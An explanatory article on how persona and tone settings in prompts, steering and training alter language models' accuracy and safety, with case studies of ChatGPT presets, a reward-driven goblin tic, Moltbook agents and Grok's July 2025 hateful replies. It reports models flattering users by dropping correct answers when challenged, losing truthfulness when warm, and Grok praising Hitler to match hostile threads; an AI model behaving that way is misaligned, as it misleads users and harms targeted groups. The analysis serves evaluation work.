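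Low conscientiousness has the largest effect, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. GPT-4.1 lost 39 points here and 17 on MMLU, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 5 and 1. The paper's text reports a loss of 20 to 40 points on safety tests for all three models it discusses, but its tables show Llama 4 Maverick losing at most about 12. With low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1 also changed its answer 98.8% of the time when a user challenged it, up from 9.5%.

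High extraversion is closer to what a company might request, since its adjectives include "friendly", "talkative" and "cheerful". High extraversion lowered truthfulness in all five models, by 3 to 9 points.

High agreeableness lowered truthfulness in every model by 2 to 8 points compared with medium agreeableness, but changed scores by at most 2.3 points compared with no trait setting. The effect of high extraversion also grows, to between 7 and 16 points, when the medium setting is the baseline. The medium setting is in some ways a fairer control because its prompt has the same layout as the high setting's. But medium agreeableness describes a character who is neither trustful nor distrustful, which may itself make a model more sceptical of popular myths.

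### Expert personas and accuracy

Developers often write "you are an expert in biology" hoping to get more accurate answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that such personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, improving on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in the question's subfield. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks when it played an expert in a very narrow topic, twice as many as it improved on.

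Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reach a more negative conclusion about accuracy. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the average on one group of tests fell from 52.6 to 34.4 with an expert prompt and to 35.1 with a random prompt, so the claim to expertise can't be the main cause of the drop, at least in this model. Their method, PRISM, uses a persona only for requests whose intent suits it, and it kept the average at 52.6.

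The evidence gives little reason to expect an expert persona to add knowledge. Ji and colleagues found that roles could make replies more specialized, but judges disagreed on whether the replies became more correct. An expert persona is more useful for setting the level and vocabulary of an answer, and the developer should check the facts separately.

### When the model knows about the user

Many products also give the model information about the user, which can shift its tone even without an instruction. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short profiles of invented users, covering traits such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared each reply with one written without the profile. If the profile made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would pick the personalized reply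 half the time.

When giving personal advice, the personalized models sounded more sympathetic but also challenged the user more. Across 250 requests, the judge found the personalized reply more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. On 250 questions about who was to blame in a quarrel, sympathy and hedging rose again, but the judgement of blame didn't change.

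In debates the effect reversed. After the user agreed or disagreed with the model's argument, the judge rated the personalized reply as more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time. Kelley and Riedl tested one model with neutral text instead of a profile and found no such effect, so the extra length wasn't the cause. Over ten rounds of argument, a profile alone did not make that model abandon its position significantly more often, but a profile combined with an opponent who argued from personal experience did.

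Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, which was adviser in one case and peer in the other. That is plausible, but they never asked a model the same question in both roles. The advice and debate tests also differ in subject, wording and what the judge scored. Asking "Should I quit my job?" once as a request for advice and once as a debate would test the explanation directly. Being open to another opinion is not a fault in a debate that has no right answer. On factual questions, a profile did not systematically increase agreement with the user.

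### The same profile through another channel

Safety results from testing a persona in a system prompt may not carry over if a developer later applies the same traits by activation steering, as *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study gave four open models 25 personality profiles by system prompt, by a system prompt with sample dialogues, and by steering, and counted unsafe answers to harmful requests.

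With system prompts, mostly the same profiles were risky in all four models. These results did not predict which profiles would be risky under steering. One model was most vulnerable to steering, and the other three to system prompts. In one model, a profile that was among the safest as a prompt became the least safe when steered, even after the researchers matched how strongly the persona showed in harmless conversation.

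Adding sample dialogues to the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe answers in all four models, but part of the drop may come from the dialogues themselves rather than the persona. In one model, harmless examples without any persona also lowered the rate slightly. A safety test therefore covers only the model tested and the method used to set the persona, and moving a persona from the prompt into steering requires a new test.

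### When the change is a correct reading

Tone and content are not fully separable, so some of these changes may be what the developer asked for. A cautious technician who says "this will probably fix it" is making a different claim from a confident one who says "this will fix it". Luz de Araujo and colleagues expect an uneducated character to do worse on a physics test than one with a degree, so their measures count a lower score as fidelity to the persona. The models met this expectation only inconsistently.

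The argument applies well to low conscientiousness. The prompt by Fitz and colleagues describes the character as "extremely negligent, and extremely careless", and a careless character gets things wrong. They suggest that more capable models may play a character more accurately, which could explain why GPT-4.1's scores fell so much more than Llama 3 8B's. The argument also applies to low agreeableness, which lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by 20 to 32 points in all five models, because its adjectives include "immoral" and "dishonest".

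This applies much less well to warmth and extraversion. Being friendly or cheerful doesn't imply believing myths, and a kind nurse still tells a frightened patient that coughing won't stop a heart attack. One way to decide whether a change follows from the requested tone is to ask whether a competent person using that tone would make the same change.

Caution can also be checked numerically, because useful hedging is more common where the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the original assistant hedges on 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If a cautious version hedges on 30% and 70%, customers can still treat a hedge as a warning. If it hedges on 60% of both, a hedge no longer gives them any information about whether the answer is right.

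A model can interpret a trait setting correctly and still produce a bad result for the product. A developer who sets conscientiousness to 1 to get a relaxed, slightly untidy style has also asked for negligence, because low conscientiousness includes both.

### Whether a more explicit specification helps

A developer can be more explicit by naming the wanted features of the wording instead of a broad trait, for example "use contractions and no headings" instead of "low conscientiousness". The prompt then no longer asks for carelessness, which should reduce how much carelessness spills over into other behavior, but none of these studies tests this.

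The developer can also state what must not change. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried prompts that spelled out how a persona should and should not affect the answer. These made only the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, less sensitive to irrelevant details. Current commercial models follow instructions better than those did, so they may benefit too. However, the experiment concerned names and colours, and it may be harder to stop a warm tone from making a model agree more than to stop a favourite colour from affecting its algebra.

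Training gives less reason for optimism. Models trained on the warm replies became less accurate, even though the instructions for rewriting those replies explicitly required the same facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they leave open whether either would work. In earlier experiments on other language tasks, Luz de Araujo found that models generalized better and kept more of their original performance when trained first on the task and then on a mixture of task and specification examples.

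A direct test for tone would compare three prompts of equal length:

- "Be warm", followed by irrelevant text
- "Be warm", followed by "If the customer is wrong about the fault, say so in the first sentence"
- the second instruction without the request for warmth, followed by irrelevant text

If the second prompt gives a lower A than the first and raters find its replies just as warm, the explicit instruction has reduced spillover without making the tone less warm. The third prompt is used to measure how much the model still agrees when it isn't asked to be warm.

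## What deployed products and agents show

Experiments on personas usually collect hundreds or thousands of replies, while a popular product can produce millions, so rare effects are more likely to appear in the product. Suppose a new prompt makes a support assistant use an odd phrase in one reply in a thousand. A test with 400 replies has a 67% chance of missing the phrase (0.999<sup>400</sup> ≈ 0.67), but a million real replies would contain it about a thousand times. Products can also reveal effects that nobody thought to test for.

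Evidence from deployed products and agents usually lacks a comparison. Users choose their own settings, companies change several things at once, and nobody sees the replies the same users would have received without the change.

### The controls in ChatGPT

Users can set ChatGPT's tone in three ways. The first is to choose a preset under "Base style and tone". OpenAI's help page lists a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The second is to adjust four "characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis), setting each to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date these settings to December 2025. The third is to write custom instructions in a free-text field, which OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) recommends for preferences about tone, level of detail and areas of focus.

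The presets and characteristics alone allow 7 × 3<sup>4</sup>, or 567, combinations. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Simo explains that many people prefer simple, guided choices, while power users want finer control. This supports using structured settings regardless of how the model processes them, since picking "More" from a menu is easier than describing a tone.

According to OpenAI, a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules, and it doesn't determine the style of emails or code that a user requests. A saved memory or an instruction in the conversation can override the preset.

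Among ChatGPT's adjustable characteristics, emojis and headers are easy to count, but warmth and enthusiasm are not. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the "Less" settings for warmth and enthusiasm as making the tone more neutral or calmer while keeping the response's length and completeness, but it includes no such limit for the "More" settings.

OpenAI's page gives warmer and less warm versions of tips for a job interview, both 26 words long. The less warm version mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. The warmer one leaves out both and includes "You've got this". These are only illustrations of how ChatGPT might answer, but they show how a friendly tone can leave less room for advice when the length is fixed.

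### What OpenAI has and hasn't disclosed

At least some of these controls work through a prompt. OpenAI has published part of the system prompt for Nerdy, a preset it has since withdrawn. It also announced a more conversational default personality in a January 2026 release note titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

The Nerdy preset had a training reward as well as a prompt, so a preset can involve more than a prompt. OpenAI's help pages and release notes don't give the prompts for the current presets or explain how a setting such as "More" warmth reaches the model. The setting might add a sentence to the system prompt, or supply a level that the model has learned to follow, as in SteerLM.

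They don't report any measurement of the settings' effects either. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) claims that the new models follow custom instructions better, but gives no figures. It illustrates better instruction following in general with one conversation in which a user asks for six words in every reply. GPT-5 breaks the rule in the second of its three replies, while GPT-5.1 Instant keeps it in all three, though its last reply, "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals," is ungrammatical. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* gives a reviewer's impression, after trying the characteristics for a weekend, that they worked instantly.

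The help page on presets comes closest to public data, with seven sample replies to each of nine requests. For a request for quick advice before a presentation, the Efficient reply is 24 words long and the Cynical reply is 70. The Efficient reply also suggests repeating one core message, while the default reply suggests a deep breath and eye contact. The presets may affect content as well as manner, but two replies under the same preset might differ just as much. Asking the question twenty times under each preset and counting how often each recommendation appears would help settle this.

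Outsiders would find that test laborious for custom instructions, because OpenAI rules out offering them through an API, which would let a program send the requests. ChatGPT's default style also keeps changing. The release notes list five changes between January and May 2026. ChatGPT became more conversational, then more measured, and then began to use fewer caveats, fewer teasers such as "If you want…", and fewer gratuitous emojis, in that order. A user who set warmth to "More" in January and judged the result in May would be comparing different models as well as different settings.

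### The Nerdy personality and the goblins

OpenAI described one preset in detail in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) because it went wrong. OpenAI says users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

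The habit of mentioning creatures still seemed harmless. It became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users of the Nerdy preset. The preset's prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language to undercut pretension. The published part of the prompt doesn't mention creatures.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher with Nerdy than without it by a factor of

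(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This doesn't yet show that the preset was responsible, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are common. OpenAI reports that goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after it withdrew the preset in mid-March. This is better evidence, because the preset's users moved to the default personality and presumably kept their interests. In its release note at the time, OpenAI gave simpler options and better responses as its reasons for withdrawing Nerdy and didn't mention goblins.

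#### The reward behind the habit

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. To see whether it also encouraged mentions of goblins, staff used the coding agent Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

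OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% implies at least 21, since 16 out of 21 is the smallest fraction that rounds to it. If the reward were equally likely to score creature mentions higher or lower, it would score them higher in 16 or more of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the advantage was or how the reward worked. Perhaps the reward was meant to recognize playfulness, and calling a software bug a "little goblin" was an easy way to seem playful.

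The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The habit would still be rare without the prompt, but nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic did not include the prompt.

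OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training, and describes a feedback loop that could have spread it further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and mentions goblins even more often.

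The last two steps could explain why GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy preset, mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, though most uses of "frog" were relevant. The help page for presets has a sample reply in the Friendly style that includes the phrase "a fuzzy chaos gremlin", but it answers a question about teaching a raccoon tennis. That sort of joke suits the question, so the sample isn't good evidence of the tic.

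#### The fixes

Besides withdrawing the preset, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so it also added a rule to the Codex prompt to suppress the habit, which a few adjectives had helped produce. The rule, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, forbids talk of six named creatures and any other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

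The company doesn't report how well the rule works, but it published a command that starts Codex without it. A user could run the same requests with and without the rule and compare how often the outputs mention goblins.

OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the decisive test of its explanation. Something else in training could have raised mentions both with and without the prompt. Still, the audit of the reward, the drop after the preset's withdrawal and the examples in GPT-5.5's data all fit the company's account and together make it convincing. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines, in a controlled setting, how a trained goblin habit carries over to other prompts, including the opening of the Nerdy prompt and the rule from Codex.

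A developer who measures only features chosen in advance would miss this kind of spillover, because nobody testing a playful tone would think to count mentions of goblins. OpenAI included them in its first check only because someone had happened to notice a few.

### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Some agent software keeps the persona in a file called SOUL.md and adds it to the system prompt at the start of each session. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write the posts and comments.

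Thirteen agents ran for a week on the agent software OpenClaw, with about 400 sessions each. The control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default SOUL.md. Four agents differed from it in their SOUL.md, four in the underlying model, and four in AGENTS.md, a file of working rules. The agents couldn't edit their own SOUL.md, which prevented one source of change.

The four personas were prose under headings such as "Core Truths", "Vibe" and "Boundaries". The table shows how these agents and the control wrote.

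| Agent | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 9.30 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| Mirror | 84.25 | 4.82 | 7.65 | 0.09 |
| Control | 91.93 | 7.81 | 10.84 | 0.26 |
| Contrarian | 122.10 | 23.37 | 32.70 | 0.92 |
| Explainer | 261.47 | 6.17 | 10.59 | 0.33 |

Changing only SOUL.md raised the average length from 9.30 to 261.47 words, a factor of 28. But the files contain almost explicit instructions to this effect. Oracle's includes "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and a rule against questions, while Explainer's includes instructions to give complete answers with plenty of examples. The result is good evidence that a model can follow explicit requests about length on a live site, amid posts from strangers, but not that a trait level such as low extraversion would have a similar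 effect.

The agents followed some parts of their files less well. Explainer is supposed to check for understanding before it finishes explaining, but it asked fewer questions than the control. Contrarian, described as intellectually confident, hedged 3.6 times as often as the control. Oracle's file specifies only one post or comment per long session, but the instructions shared by all thirteen agents call for comments in every session. Wilson and colleagues don't report how often each agent posted, so readers can't tell which instruction Oracle followed.

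#### Reminders and single agents

Each personality agent received a scheduled message about every twenty minutes telling it to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", which added up to some 400 reminders to follow its file. The study can't show whether the personas would have lasted without the reminders.

Each condition also had only one agent. An agent's sessions share a history, so 400 sessions from one agent are much weaker evidence than sessions from 400 separate agents. The agents with modified working rules show how erratic single cases can be. Ghost and Sentinel had the same cautious rules, including reluctance to join new communities, but only Sentinel kept a memory. Ghost posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent, while Sentinel posted in four.

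Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost explored widely because it had no memory of earlier visits and so formed no habits. But Drifter had no memory either, and it posted in only five communities although it was allowed to roam. Running several copies of each agent would show whether Ghost's wide range was due to chance.

The same two agents' rules include a preference for short, measured responses, but their posts and comments averaged about 89 words, compared with 78 for the two agents without that preference. The preference was one line near the end of a long rules file and had no visible effect on length, whereas the request for brevity that dominated Oracle's persona had a very large effect. The difference could be due to the wording, the instruction's position, the reminders or chance.

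#### Comparing the persona with the model

In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call the personality specification the "dominant behavioral lever". Average length varied far more with changes to SOUL.md than with changes to the model or the working rules. It ranged from 95.60 to 215.87 words across the four agents with other models, and from 66.24 to 93.15 words across the four with modified working rules.

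The width of that range depends on which personas the researchers wrote. Four moderately different personas might have produced a smaller range than the four models did, and a persona limited to three words would have produced a larger one. The agents with other models also received a different scheduled message, which asked them to engage with the platform but didn't mention SOUL.md, so they differed from the control in the reminder as well as the model. Wilson and colleagues later write that no configuration layer dominates in every respect.

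A persona file can also matter less for what agents do than for how they write. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five agents for 30 hours in an island world without their SOUL.md files and with a shorter system prompt, and found no clear difference in the range of their activities. The agents still had their memory files, and the comparison didn't cover tone, so the result is compatible with the large differences in length on Moltbook.

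### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users of the social network X who mention its account. In early July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an update that had added old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

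The company reported running ablations to find the instructions responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified:

- a description of Grok as blunt and willing to offend "people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to work out a post's tone, context and language and to match them in the reply
- an instruction to sound human and be engaging, without repeating what the post already contains

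All three instructions are mainly about manner. The second would look harmless in the support assistant's prompt, and Mirror's SOUL.md on Moltbook contains much the same idea. According to xAI, the second instruction led Grok to prioritize consistency with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. xAI also found that Grok could override its core values in order to be engaging.

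The explanation is plausible because tone and content are hard to separate in a hateful thread. A reply that reflects the language of an insult usually repeats the insult. An instruction to match only the user's level of formality would be narrower, though xAI doesn't report testing one.

#### How far to trust xAI's explanation

xAI's statement gives no results from the ablations, such as how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each line. Outsiders couldn't easily repeat them either. Willison found that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published.

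Another prompt change from the same week is a rival explanation for Grok's praise of Hitler. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI revised Grok's system prompt that Monday, the day before it suspended the bot. In the new version, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* links the praise to that instruction.

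In both explanations, the cause was a few lines of prose in a prompt, and xAI said that the faulty update was independent of the underlying model. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a small prompt change can have severe effects within hours, but weaker evidence about which lines caused them. The two changes may also have worked together, in which case removing either might have prevented the worst replies.

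#### Replaying the old prompts

The Decoder reports that New York Times journalists accessed Grok through the API, supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different times, and asked 41 political questions under each. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Grok's business version, which didn't have these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

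The prompts changed Grok's factual claims as well as its opinions. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt, which called for politically incorrect answers. "Politically incorrect" can describe a blunt tone, but here it evidently also affected the model's conclusions.

The journalists replayed the prompts, so month-to-month differences in what users asked can't explain the results. The test is limited as evidence about tone because it scored political positions, and its single questions did not recreate the hostile threads that xAI blamed for Grok's worst replies.

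### Adding the missing comparison

A company can get the comparison these cases lack by giving a random share of its users the new specification while the rest keep the old one. Both groups then use the same model in the same week and ask about similar things. For the support assistant, the developer should randomize by customer, not by message, so that no customer gets a warm reply followed by a curt one.

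The developer could then compare the rate of every word w, including those nobody thought to look for:

lift(w) = (uses of w per million words, new prompt) / (uses of w per million words, old prompt)

If "router" has a lift of 1.02 and "gremlin" has a lift of 40, "gremlin" is worth investigating. Among thousands of words, some will have a high lift by chance, so the developer should ignore very rare words and check the rest against a second week of replies.

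Randomly assigning a prompt wouldn't reveal a habit the model learned in training, because both groups would show it. To find such a habit, the developer needs the same word counts for the previous model, ideally on the same requests. Random assignment would also be a poor way to discover a problem like Grok's hateful replies, since real users would have to receive them first. Before any release, the developer can run the new prompt on stored conversations, including the most hostile ones, and read the replies that differ most from the old ones.
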